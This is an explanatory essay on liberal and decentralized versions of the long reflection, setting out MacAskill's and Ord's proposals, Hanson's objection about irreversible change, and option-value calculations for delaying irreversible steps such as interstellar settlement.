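# Liberal and Decentralized Versions of the Long Reflection

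## The long reflection and the charge that it is illiberal

The long reflection is a proposed period of safety in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking major irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems or permanently entrenching one set of values. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea at Oxford in the late 2010s. Its defenders argue that a civilization, like a sensible person, should think before doing something it cannot undo. Critics object that it would mean a world authority preventing everyone from making major changes for centuries while somebody looks for the right answer and then applies it to everyone else.

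### The argument for waiting

The argument starts from moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what is good or right rather than about the facts. In *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, an interview that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published in January 2018 for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill observed that people treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. A sensible person would refuse a beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to contain poison, because the badness of an outcome matters as well as its likelihood. But in ethics, people choose a theory the way a football fan supports a team, and then reason as though rival theories had no chance of being true. MacAskill thinks they should divide their confidence among several theories and consider what is at stake under each.

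He bases his doubt on history. Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious, defended slavery. Kant ranked the races and saw no place for women in civil society. Anyone who thinks the present generation has escaped errors of that size needs to explain how it did so.

People in that position have a reason to put off whatever they cannot undo. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose, using invented figures, that a civilization expanding into space now would have a 30% chance of doing so with the right values, that reflection would raise the chance to 40%, and that the delay would lose a thousandth of everything the future could contain. If a future built on the wrong values is worth nothing, expanding now secures 30% of the achievable value in expectation, and waiting secures just under 40%. The result depends on the inputs, and a critic can deny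 that reflection would improve the odds by much, or at all, and can point to harms of waiting that the calculation leaves out.

The most obvious of those drawbacks is that humanity might not survive the wait. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. If that risk were one in a thousand each year, humanity's chance of getting through ten thousand years would be about one in 22,000. The proposal therefore puts existential security first, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Reflection comes second, and the large irreversible commitments come last. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, sets out this sequence and collects the durations that writers have suggested, which range from centuries to millions of years.

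The entry also includes an objection to removing existential risk first and reflecting afterwards. A world could hardly remove nearly all of that risk without making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space or human enhancement, and the reflection should come before those decisions.

Humanity could also survive in perfect comfort and still lose most of its potential through lock-in, in which some value, institution or course becomes extremely hard or impossible to change. MacAskill uses the narrower term "value lock-in" for an event after which one value system, or one set of them, lasts for an extremely long time. *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, Reason's article on his 2022 book, gives the founding of a world government as an example of such an event. MacAskill therefore counts a world government among the dangers, though critics expect his proposal to need one.

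### MacAskill's 2018 interviews

Much of the criticism goes back to remarks that MacAskill made on two podcasts in 2018. In the first, the interview with Wiblin, he said that people have different values and ideal futures, so they cannot unite behind a single purpose for civilization, but they might unite behind an intermediate goal that looks good from nearly every point of view. He proposed a world that had reduced extinction risk to practically zero and had far more intelligence and empirical knowledge than ours. For tens of thousands of years, its people would not move to the stars or build civilization in one particular way. Perhaps 10 billion of them would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value and what the meaning of life is.

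MacAskill called 10,000 years "absolutely nothing" compared with the billions that might follow, and likened the exercise to thinking about one's values before choosing a career. The comparison is arithmetically fair, since 10,000 years is the same fraction of a billion years as seven hours is of an eighty-year life. When Wiblin teased him about turning whole planets over to academic philosophy, MacAskill conceded that the conclusion might look self-serving coming from a moral philosopher, but stood by it.

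Critics quote this passage. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, presents it as a description of the plan, then argues that halting growth and expansion would make people reason worse. MacAskill was speaking loosely, in answer to a question about what the process would ideally look like. Still, he did not say who would keep 10 billion people from leaving, or what would happen to those who tried.

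The second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), appeared that September. Its host, Lucas Perry, asked how anyone should build powerful AI without knowing which values are correct. MacAskill advised postponing the question of where society should head until people could think about it for a very long time, perhaps "a million years or something". He put the Earth's remaining life at half a billion to a billion years and the time before the stars burn out at a hundred trillion. If each period were scaled down to an eighty-year life, a million years would take up a month or two of the first and about 25 seconds of the second.

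MacAskill opposed simply telling obedient, extremely intelligent AI systems to find out what is right and do it. Although he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, he called this "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would close off other options. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new kinds of experience that could inform moral judgment, while people kept the judgment itself or handed it over gradually over a very long period.

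When asked whether any of this would happen, he said he thought it very unlikely, because billions of people in many nations seldom coordinate anything so carefully, though he mentioned the eradication of smallpox as an exception. He added that it would be very promising if even just the leaders of the United States, China and Russia came to see the importance of such a period. This top-down approach is the closest he came in either conversation to describing a political mechanism.

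A liberal could accept much of what was said in the same conversations. In the interview Wiblin and Harris published, MacAskill said that the arrangement should lock in as little as possible. It should commit humanity only to things that seem good on almost any view, including intelligence, empirical understanding, empathy, cooperation and more time, and not to a single moral method. He also allowed that the reflection might end without agreement, in which case one part of civilization might live by common-sense values such as art and flourishing while other large parts pursued pure bliss.

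MacAskill suggested an even more decentralized option to Perry: dividing the universe equally among the ten billion people alive and letting them trade. He estimated that each person would get perhaps a thousand galaxies. He thought this would turn out pretty well, although he was not sure that anyone could enforce the division into the far future.

MacAskill's other hesitation about the scheme is that, if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it. He believes this would be a great loss, because he thinks the best possible universe is far better than a merely excellent one, and small differences between theories could lead to very different universes. Hedonistic utilitarians want as much pleasure as possible, while preference utilitarians want people to get as much as possible of what they prefer. The two groups agree about most practical questions today, but MacAskill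 suspects that with unlimited technology they would build very different worlds. So the pluralism of the interviews is largely a means to keep people from shutting out the truth by accident and to provide a settlement if nobody finds it. Many liberals hold the stronger view that people may live by their own values even when those values are mistaken.

In 2018, MacAskill concluded from moral uncertainty that people should do as much good as they can without violating anyone's rights, since such violations are extremely serious according to the theories that forbid them. This points towards the stronger position, though he did not apply the constraint to the long reflection. A defender of the long reflection could apply it, which would rule out many ways of keeping people on Earth.

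### The charge in three parts

Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the liberal objection in *Liberalism Forever*. By liberalism they mean market economies under democratic government. They call the long reflection "faint-heartedly liberal" because it sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice. They argue that liberal societies grow economically and that this growth changes them radically. An economy growing at 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries. A society that meant to spend those two centuries preparing for such change would first have to block it, and Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would require banning space settlement and AI development.

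They also consider a more charitable reading, that liberal societies may already have been engaged in a long reflection for centuries through elections, markets and public argument. They say that if this is so, they cannot tell what new process the proponents want.

The argument is weak where it moves from growth to prohibition. An economy could in principle grow 360-fold without anyone settling another star or permanently fixing a value system, so a reflection that ruled out only those acts would not need to restrict growth. Ord takes this position in a reply to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay on the human failings that such a period would have to repair. He calls the ban on all new technology a straw man and says he would delay only radical technologies and choices. But the dispute depends largely on whether growth itself would carry a society past points of no return.

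Goldstein and Salib also count dividing space equally among all persons as an illiberal regime, alongside common ownership. But they object on grounds of efficiency, because finely divided ownership makes bargaining costly and lets holdouts block useful projects. It is hard to see why equal starting shares followed by free exchange would violate anyone's liberty.

The charge combines three independent claims. The first is that a long reflection would be centrally planned. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, argues that preventing irreversible change for centuries would take coordination strong and intrusive enough to be called "world government". Some supporters also describe the reflection as planned. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, presents it as a collective planning process and objects to leaving the universe to the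 "accidental and unplanned decisions of private actors". The essay also suggests that AI could compress a thousand years of work into a few, which would shorten the period of restraint, though the process would still be planned.

Another objection is that the long reflection would require coercion. In a 2020 blog post that Hanson quotes, Felix Stocker argues that many individuals and groups would have to give up short-term gains, and that only authoritarian institutions could stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest. A planner without such powers could only give advice, which a single defector with a starship could ignore.

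The remaining claim is that the process would end by imposing one final answer. Goldstein and Salib give grounds for this claim when they explain that the losers of an election accept the result because every democratic policy is provisional and they expect another chance. They then imagine a superintelligent AI that completes the reflection in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people reject. Either society must obey, which is illiberal, or the AI must argue its case in public like everyone else and may persuade hardly anyone. In 2018, MacAskill had already refused to let machines decide, so the example counts more against other versions of the proposal than against his. But the same difficulty would arise if a council of human philosophers announced the answer.

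An arrangement can have one of these faults without the others. A treaty that banned launching ships to other stars would be coercive, but it would not plan how anybody should live. A thousand independent communities with no common planner or police could drift into a condition that none of them could later change. Defenders and sympathetic writers have therefore answered different parts of the charge. Prohibiting only a few irreversible acts reduces the coercion, but somebody still has to enforce the prohibition. Spreading reflection over many communities removes the central plan, but it does not settle what happens when one community takes a step that binds all the others. Giving up the idea of a final stage addresses the complaint about an imposed answer, but by itself does little about coercion or central planning.

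## Ord's version: hold back only the irreversible steps

In *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk, Ord (2020) keeps the sequence of security first and reflection second, and calls the third phase "achieving our potential". But he says humanity could move forward before completing the reflection, as long as it was "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold step that could lock in a substantial part of the future.

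We can call this the minimal version of the long reflection, because people would refrain only from the few acts that might be major irreversible mistakes.

### Enough confidence for each step

Under this rule, the waiting time varies from act to act. Ord guesses that centuries of reflection, or more, would be worthwhile before major irreversible changes, and that humanity could take even longer to decide whether to settle other galaxies. Reaching them would take millions of years, and a delay of ten thousand years would add only 1% to a million-year journey.

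The harm done by delay matters as well as the size of the risk. Delaying intergalactic settlement by a century would do almost no harm. A treatment that stops ageing might entrench whoever holds power when it arrives, but if it were delayed by a century, nearly everyone now alive would die before it arrived, and that loss might outweigh the better odds that a century of study would bring.

Ord writes that during the reflection "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold". He offers the Renaissance as a model because its intellectual projects spanned several centuries and many fields. In an interview about the book with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he said that many people might have other projects to pursue, and described the reflection as a public conversation they could join if they wished.

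The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) asks who chose the Renaissance. Most people took no part in it, and perhaps a group of artists and philosophers made it happen without anyone else deciding anything. A liberal might find it reassuring that nobody had to command it. The Renaissance is a fair model for the conversation Ord wants, but not for the restraint, because in those same centuries Europeans conquered much of the Americas and destroyed societies that no one could afterwards restore.

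### Minimising lock-in without absolute bans

Ord's guiding principle for the period is to minimise lock-in or, as he also puts it, to preserve humanity's options. This can't mean keeping every option available, because some options close off many others, with deliberate extinction the extreme case. In an endnote, he observes that one might therefore conclude that humanity should lock in only the principle of minimising lock-in.

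Ord finds this elegant and reasonable, but thinks something softer would probably be better. Humanity could delay its own ability to choose the dangerous options, or require a large supermajority before anyone took them, as the parties to constitutions and contracts often do. This would help prevent accidental extinction while still allowing for the unlikely discovery that extinction would be for the best.

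The preference follows from the moral uncertainty that motivates the proposal. People who ban something forever must be sure that the ban will always be right, but they can delay it with less certainty. If a society had to approve a step in two votes a generation apart, and each vote independently had a one-in-ten chance of going wrong, the chance of both going wrong would be one in a hundred. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because the same prejudice can mislead many generations in a row, as the history of slavery shows. A supermajority rule stops a narrow majority from committing everyone, but it also gives a minority a veto. With a two-thirds threshold, slightly more than a third of the voters could keep the others on Earth indefinitely.

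Ord's example also shows that replacing a ban with a vote does not always make an arrangement more liberal. If a large supermajority chose extinction, the people who voted against it would die too. Anyone who thinks individuals have rights against majorities will want an absolute ban in this case, or at least a unanimous vote.

Existential security creates a further difficulty, because a lasting commitment to avoid catastrophe is itself a kind of lock-in. Ord accepts this but argues that a little lock-in can prevent much more. Michael Aird's *What is existential security?* (2020, posted as MichaelA) gives the figures behind the commitment. If existential risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential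 catastrophe. Aird adds that the risk need not keep falling if it starts low enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over a trillion years would be about 1%.

Ord concludes that humanity needs a strict "risk budget" for its entire future. Enforcing it would take a lot of government, because somebody would have to estimate the risk of each new technology, keep a running total over thousands of years and refuse whatever would exceed the budget. Perhaps for this reason, Ord also suggests a softer commitment, modeled on constitutions, that later generations could overturn, but only with great difficulty.

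But constitutions may be revisable only under present conditions. Countries replace theirs after revolutions and defeats, or because a neighbour's works better. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that a global government's constitution could last an extremely long time, because there would be no competing states and advanced AI could help entrench it. A commitment that its founders meant to be revisable could then become permanent. Ord told Fitch about a related danger, that institutions which must never fail even once might overreach without anyone recognizing it, and so diminish humanity's potential in another way.

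### Aird's answer to the totalitarian reading

Aird also defended the idea against the suspicion that it needs a dictatorship. In 2020, after he had collected early statements of the idea, including MacAskill's remark about 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a forum reader asked him how anyone would get the whole population to work on moral philosophy, when many people have no interest in it or talent for it. The reader also asked how anyone would stop a person or group from acting alone in a way that affected the long-term future. The reader could see how a totalitarian world government might manage this, but assumed that nobody intended one.

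Aird replied that he did not think everyone should work on these questions, and that Ord did not either. He suggested that MacAskill might have meant the 10 billion people best suited to the work, out of a larger population, or might have included those who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going. He also expected the process to take less than 10,000 years.

In his reply about unilateral action, Ord narrows the prohibition. A long reflection would only have to stop an act until people were confident that it would not be a major, irreversible mistake. Relatively minor acts could go ahead, and so could acts that people were already very confident were good, even if they had long-term effects. People could certainly still consider any act with long-term effects.

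This is much narrower than a ban on change, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. If the required confidence is 99%, an act with a 2% chance of being a major irreversible mistake has to wait, even if it is probably harmless. Liberals usually put the burden on whoever wants to restrict other people. Aird could answer that the liberal presumption depends on being able to put things right afterwards, through compensation, repeal or another election, which is impossible after an irreversible mistake. This answer is convincing for extinction, but weaker where people disagree about whether an act is irreversible, which is the problem Hanson raises.

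Aird did not think anyone had a detailed answer to the question of enforcement. He saw it as roughly equivalent to asking how humanity could keep existential risk low enough for the whole period. This gave him some comfort, because a civilization that had reached the long reflection would probably have needed decent ways of stopping dangerous unilateral acts to survive that long.

This is a reasonable prediction about competence, but it is less reassuring about liberty, since a civilization might have made itself safe by watching everybody. Some safety measures also would not carry over. In the 2020 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord recommends that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA so that customers cannot obtain dangerous pathogens. Screening would lower the risk of an engineered pandemic, but it would not stop a ship from leaving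 for another star.

Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) is more encouraging about who would need watching. It points out that existential risks have so far come largely from state militaries and large companies, and expects the same of future biotechnology and AI. Belfield concludes that prevention should concentrate on those actors, and that mass surveillance of individuals would bring too little benefit to justify it. If he is right, whatever institution or agreement enforces the prohibition could resemble an arms-control inspectorate, whose inspectors would visit launch sites and laboratories but not private homes. But the argument holds only while irreversible acts remain expensive. A defender of the minimal version has to hope that we never reach a world where anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, which Belfield calls a contrived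 hypothetical.

Five years after Aird's concession, the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still listed how to avoid lock-in or authoritarianism as an open question. Another was how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would be enough to keep the world stable.

### Seven acts

To make the rule easier to judge, the table sorts seven acts by Aird's test and gives Ord's delays and supermajorities for those that have to wait.

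| Act | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a new city | Allowed | Residents can rebuild it or leave |
| Selling a drug that wears off when patients stop taking it | Allowed | Patients can change their minds |
| Adopting a national constitution | Allowed, if later generations can amend it | Other countries keep their own systems |
| Making heritable changes to a whole population | Delayed | Descendants may be unable to recover what they have lost, or may no longer want it |
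| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Research allowed, large-scale use delayed | Stopping may become harder the longer it goes on |
| Sending self-replicating probes to other stars | Delayed until a supermajority agrees | Nobody could recall them |
| Releasing a pathogen that could kill everyone | Forbidden | Extinction is impossible to undo at any cost |

The probes are the clearest case for delay. A self-replicating probe would land, mine local materials and build copies of itself, which would travel on and do the same. If each probe built two successors, the fortieth generation would contain about a trillion, and anyone who regretted the launch would be unable to call them back. Preventing a launch would also not restrict most people, because very few could build such a machine.

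Liberals sometimes want lock-in, which complicates applying Ord's principle to national constitutions. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would affect the principle of human dignity. Someone who followed Ord's principle mechanically would object to the clause, though it binds only one country and protects the freedom to argue about everything else. The same clause in a world constitution would be much harder to judge, because it might prevent the worst forms of tyranny but might also fix one understanding of dignity permanently.

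Heritable changes are difficult because a population can change through choices that are each harmless and reversible for humanity. When parents alter one child's genes, the old variants survive in everyone else. But if a tenth of the remaining unaltered families chose the change in each generation, only about 12% would be left after twenty generations. An enforcing body could stop this only by interfering with parents, which is one of the things liberals most dislike. If it did nothing, humanity could lose the option of remaining unaltered. Ord told Fitch that the long reflection should consider whether all humans ought to share certain qualities or should change in diverse ways over centuries or millions of years, but parents may settle that question before the discussion gets far.

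With sunlight reflection, the trouble may start even earlier. The political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that research could itself lock in deployment and so recklessly endanger future people. She thinks the mechanisms of lock-in could begin to operate while research is still at an early stage, but that targeted governance could slow or stop them. This fits Ord's preference for gradual controls over bans. It also means the enforcing body would have to supervise some apparently reversible work because it might lead to something irreversible, and this could be true of many kinds of work.

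Defenders also disagree about how strict the rule is. Belfield says that proponents of the long reflection would not engage in "transhumanist enhancement or substantial space settlement" until it is completed. By transhumanist enhancement he means using technology to go beyond ordinary human capacities. Ord asks for sufficient confidence before each step, which might come much sooner. People living on a small Mars base could come home, so Ord's rule would probably allow the base, and Belfield's might too if "substantial" excludes small bases. A self-sufficient Martian nation of ten million would be much harder to reverse, since Earth could hardly evacuate it and might be unable to stop it from launching its own probes. Its founders would have to wait until the whole inquiry ended under Belfield's account, but only until there was enough confidence about this one step under Ord's.

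### A final answer as the aim

Even if the rule restricts very little, many liberals will distrust the reflection's ultimate aim, which Ord says is a final answer to which kind of future is best. He hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one, or otherwise the answer that people would converge on through ideal reflection. If even ideal reflection left them divided, he would look for the best possible conciliation between the remaining views. *Reading List Preview* describes an endnote in which he discusses deals that would divide the galaxies between rival worldviews. Ord therefore accepts permanent disagreement only after people have failed to resolve it by reasoning, whereas many liberals would assume it from the start.

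In the 80,000 Hours interview, Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection might look like politics, with its tribalism and bad arguments. Ord agreed that people would fight over it and that political discourse was very poor. He wants participants to try to track the truth and to reach a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, rather than a truce that reflects who holds power now. If ethics turns out to be a matter of what people like, he would settle for the best achievable compromise. He also hopes much of the work can happen early, while moral philosophers and other writers can discuss ideal futures quietly because nobody can build one yet.

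Nobody can apply the thousand-year test directly, because the judges do not exist yet. Their opinions would also depend on what earlier generations had done to them. A regime that controlled the schools and archives for a millennium could probably get its subjects to agree with it. Their agreement would be evidence only if they had been free to read dissenters and to live in other ways. Ord therefore has a good reason to protect free speech and a variety of communities during the reflection, because they help people find the right answer. That reason would weaken once people were sure they had found it.

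People can look for a final answer without imposing it, but in Ord's third phase they put the results of the reflection into effect, so the liberalism of his version depends on what the results are and who has to follow them. He leaves the results open. He told Fitch that people would discuss whether to create a unified future or "let a liberal diversity of futures unfold", perhaps with a constitution to keep the different civilizations from destroying one another. He thought it might be best to settle millions of worlds and let them decide what to do. That would be a very liberal conclusion, but people who had wanted a world of their own from the start would still have had to wait for it.

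Ord is less clear about who decides when humanity is confident enough to take a step. He likes to adopt what he calls the perspective of humanity, asking what all the generations would do if they could act together as a single agent. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that people should not think this way all the time, since differences and disunity can matter a great deal. *Reading List Preview* asks who the "we" in Ord's account is, and warns that the people who turn up to reflect may come to regard those who disagree as merely unreflective. Mike Gregory and Kritika Maheshwari similarly ask advocates of constitutional protections for long-term goals who gets to decide what is best for people living in the year 3000. Requiring approval from a supermajority of the world's adults would be more liberal than leaving the decision to a council of experts, but it would take longer to approve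 anything unfamiliar.

Ord's rule leaves humanity free to go wrong through steps it could reverse. Koehler raised the possibility that people might survive all the dangers and then do the wrong thing with their future. Ord replied that if they could have turned back at any time and never did, even over millions of years, he would call this a failure to achieve humanity's potential rather than an existential catastrophe. A body that enforced only the minimal version would have no authority to correct such a failure, however confident the philosophers had become.

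## Hanson's objection and the problem of deciding what is irreversible

The minimal version works only if people can distinguish the few acts that humanity could never undo from the many that it could. Hanson challenges this assumption in his blog post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He thinks ordinary life constantly causes irreversible changes, so a rule against them would apply to almost everything people do.

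### How small choices add up

Hanson begins with the correlation among choices. People tend to choose what their neighbours choose and what they themselves chose last year, and their expectations and desires shift along with their behaviour. Within a few decades, many small choices can add up to changes so broad and deep that people could reverse them in principle, but only with enormous effort. Hanson regards such practically irreversible changes as common.

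The spread of the car is an example. A household that bought a car could reverse the decision by selling it. But as more households drove, shops moved to the edges of towns and builders laid out suburbs that were hard to cross on foot. A country that wanted to give up cars would then have to rebuild much of its housing.

A treaty against nuclear war or a programme to deflect asteroids deals with a few exceptional and localized dangers. Stopping practically irreversible change in general would require somebody to watch for drift in how billions of people live and push back before it went too far. Hanson therefore expects a long reflection to need a world government, one far more intrusive than protection against those few dangers requires.

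He then argues that people living under such a government would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and that many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the change, and the reflection might continue forever, creating the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

In the EA Forum's discussion of the post, one commenter objected that Hanson underestimates how much people already favour the status quo. Most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, and large political movements still try to slow or reverse change. The commenter meant to defend the long reflection, since this suggests it would feel less alien than Hanson supposes. But it also makes the last step of Hanson's argument more plausible, because people who settle easily into a static world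 will be slow to leave it.

Ord's supermajority rule also gives a minority this veto, but a different default would remove it. If the restraint lapsed unless a supermajority renewed it every fifty years, a minority could end it, which might free everyone to launch interstellar probes before anybody had thought the matter through. Defenders could instead set an end date, or agree to stop once new arguments no longer change people's minds. Each of these rules lowers the risk that the reflection never ends but raises the risk that it ends too soon.

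Hanson's claim about world government depends on how much the reflection forbids. He imagines a regime that prevents all practically irreversible change except what philosophical discussion needs, which is far stricter than anything Ord or Aird proposed. He also grants that people might slow change in a few areas, for limited times, to think longer about especially important actions. That is close to the minimal version with shorter deadlines. The remaining disagreement is about whether the restrictions would spread to more areas.

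### Irreversible in principle

Another commenter in the same discussion proposed a way to keep them few. The commenter noticed that much of Hanson's argument rests on changes that people could in principle reverse, and replied that a long reflection could allow very many of these, even ones that are extremely difficult to reverse. It would only have to keep a core of truth-seeking in charge of its long-term direction and strictly prohibit changes that are irreversible in principle, which nobody could undo with any amount of effort. The commenter saw criticism like Hanson's as a sign that supporters had not consistently presented the idea this way.

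Under this rule people could build suburbs, abandon old religions and adopt most new technologies, and the enforcing body would have little to do.

Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and coordination a reversal would take. With enough of both, it is unclear that any choice except total extinction is irreversible. A world dictatorship could fall after ten thousand years if enough of its subjects rose up at once. A population that had altered its genes could restore the old variants from stored samples if it still wanted them. A rule that counted such changes as reversible would permit much of what the long reflection was supposed to postpone.

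Strictly speaking, extinction is not the only exception. A radio message to another star travels at the speed of light, so nothing can overtake it. Because the universe is expanding, a fast enough probe will eventually pass beyond the reach of anything people send after it. This helps the commenter, since one of the acts that defenders most want to delay is physically irreversible.

But physics also makes many smaller losses permanent. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, nobody can recover the language. A literal ban on whatever is irreversible in principle would forbid cremating a body but allow a thousand-year tyranny. Defenders therefore need the word "major", which Aird's version of the rule includes, and deciding which losses are major requires a value judgment.

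The truth-seeking core might exclude the tyranny, because a regime that censors its critics has stopped looking for the truth. But somebody would have to decide when a society had stopped, and an official with that power could also rule against a monastery or a political party. This half of the commenter's proposal could easily require more supervision than the ban on irreversible acts.

### The value of waiting

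Environmental economists treat the problem as one of degree. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) examined the choice between preserving an area of wilderness and developing it irreversibly. Preserving the land for now has an option value, because the decision can still be made later. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. A planner who leaves it out and compares only the expected benefits of the two choices may find development slightly better. Arrow and Fisher derived the result for a decision-maker who cares only about averages, so it does not depend on a dislike of risk.

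In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

An example with invented figures shows how much waiting for information can be worth. Suppose a civilization is considering a step that would bring a gain of 100 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 200 with probability 0.3. Acting now is worth 70 − 60 = 10 on average, so a civilization that had to decide today would go ahead. If it waits, it will learn which result to expect, but the delay will reduce the gain by 5%. It will then act only if the news is good, and receive 95 with probability 0.7, which is worth 66.5 on average. The information is worth 60 because it removes a 30% chance of losing 200, while the delay reduces the expected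 gain by only 3.5.

This assumes that a bad result is permanent. Suppose instead that people could undo it and return to where they started, but would lose R in value by doing so. Acting now would then be worth 70 − 0.3R, and waiting would be better only if R exceeded about 11.7. If R were 5, acting now would be worth 68.5, which is 2 more than waiting. If R were 150, acting now would be worth only 25, which is 41.5 less than waiting.

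A ban limited to changes that are irreversible in principle would allow the step that costs 150 to undo, while a ban on every change that costs anything to undo would also block the one that costs 5. The best threshold is between the two, at 11.7, but it doesn't correspond to any natural boundary. A minimal version therefore has to set a threshold, which depends on the other figures. If p is the chance of a good result, G the gain and d the share of the gain lost by waiting, the threshold is dpG/(1 − p). The table keeps the gain at 100 and the loss at 200 and varies the rest.

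| Chance of a bad result | Share of the gain lost by waiting | Waiting is better if undoing a bad result costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 5% | 11.7 |
| 30% | 20% | 46.7 |
| 10% | 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | No threshold: acting now is better even if the loss is permanent |

The last row shows why irreversibility alone should not decide whether to act. A sensible civilization takes an irreversible step when the chance of a bad result is low enough and the loss is limited. Extinction is different because the loss far exceeds the gain from almost any single act.

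A threshold for single acts also fails to address Hanson's correlated choices. One household can reverse its purchase of a car at little cost, but it would be very expensive for a whole country to do so together. An enforcing body could charge each purchase a share of that eventual cost, as a carbon tax does with emissions, but it would have to predict which choices will spread. The alternative, and the only way to keep the minimal version minimal, is to let such choices accumulate and accept that humanity may end up in a situation it cannot easily leave.

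### If reflection fails

The calculation also assumes that waiting is certain to reveal the answer. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that, in Arrow and Fisher's case, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Ecologists may well learn what a wetland is worth within twenty years, but nothing comparable guarantees that philosophers will work out what a good future is, even after ten thousand years.

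Suppose reflection succeeds only with probability s, and a civilization whose reflection fails knows no more than it did at the start. It will still act, but later, because acting still looks better than never acting. The threshold then rises from 11.7 to 11.7 divided by s. With an even chance of success, waiting is worthwhile only if undoing the step would mean a loss of more than about 23. With a one-in-ten chance, the loss would have to exceed about 117. But if the loss of 200 is permanent, waiting is still better as long as reflection has more than about a 6% chance of success. Doubts about moral progress are therefore a good reason to restrict fewer of the practically irreversible acts, but not to permit the worst permanent ones.

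*The Long (Self-)Correction* gives reasons to put the chance of success low. It says that humans, among other flaws, lack a workable moral framework, are weak at philosophy and long-range strategy, and misjudge how competent they are at both. Fixing these flaws would take a long time and might not work. The misjudgment is especially damaging because it could lead a civilization to mistake a wrong answer for the right one. Suppose that a civilization follows whatever verdict its reflection produces, and that the verdict is equally reliable whether the step is good or bad. If the verdict is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 41. If it is right less than about 55% of the time, acting at once would have been better.

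Some knowledge also comes only from trying things. A society that let people found new kinds of communities would probably learn more about how to live than one that only discussed them, though it would learn nothing useful from an experiment that killed everyone. If Larks is right that halting material progress would make people reason worse, each new prohibition also makes reflection less likely to succeed, which weakens the case for the existing ones.

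The same example can include Hanson's fear of an endless reflection. Waiting preserves the option to act only if the waiting ends. If it never ends with probability q, and an endless reflection counts as neither a gain nor a loss, waiting is worth 66.5 × (1 − q). For a step with a permanent loss of 200, waiting is still better than acting unless q is above about 85%. For a step that people could undo with a loss of 30, acting is better once q reaches 8.3%. Hanson's argument is therefore much stronger against a broad reflection than against a narrow one.

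### What delay costs

The 5% in the example is invented, but there are published estimates of what humanity loses by waiting to settle space. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion biological humans could live around an average star, roughly a hundred trillion potential lives would be lost with each second of delay. If civilizations used the energy of the stars to run human minds on computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

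Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay removes only a small fraction of what the future could contain, while extinction removes all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same reasoning, a reflection of ten thousand years would use up about a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a permanent catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point.

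A commenter on the EA Forum described the long reflection as a consequence of taking Bostrom's argument seriously. Later and wiser people might consider it an existential catastrophe to have launched a superintelligence with the values humanity held in 2025, so a sufficiently capable society would be prepared to wait millennia before launching one.

The expansion of the universe gives an even lower estimate. Ord's 2021 paper "The Edges of Our Universe" estimates that anything leaving today could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light years away. Measured in today's distances, that limit shrinks by about one light year each year, so humanity loses about one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume annually. Over ten thousand years, the loss would be about one part in 550,000.

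Small estimates like these strengthen the case for waiting, but they also make it harder to restrict only a few acts. If delay loses a hundred-thousandth of the gain instead of 5%, the threshold in the example falls from 11.7 to about 0.002. A civilization that applied this lower threshold to everything would hold back almost any change that was at all hard to undo, and would become the static world Hanson describes.

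A defender can avoid this by estimating separately what would be lost by delaying each act, in keeping with Ord's rule. The astronomical figures apply to intergalactic settlement, but not to medical treatments that people may die waiting for. In the example, once waiting destroys more than about 86% of the gain, acting now is better even if nobody could undo a bad result. Bostrom recognised that speed matters more to someone who cares mainly about people who already exist.

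Restrictions on growth would also be expensive for people alive now. A country that gave up growth of 3% a year for thirty years would end with about two-fifths of the income it could have had. The minimal version avoids that cost only if it leaves most of the economy unrestricted.

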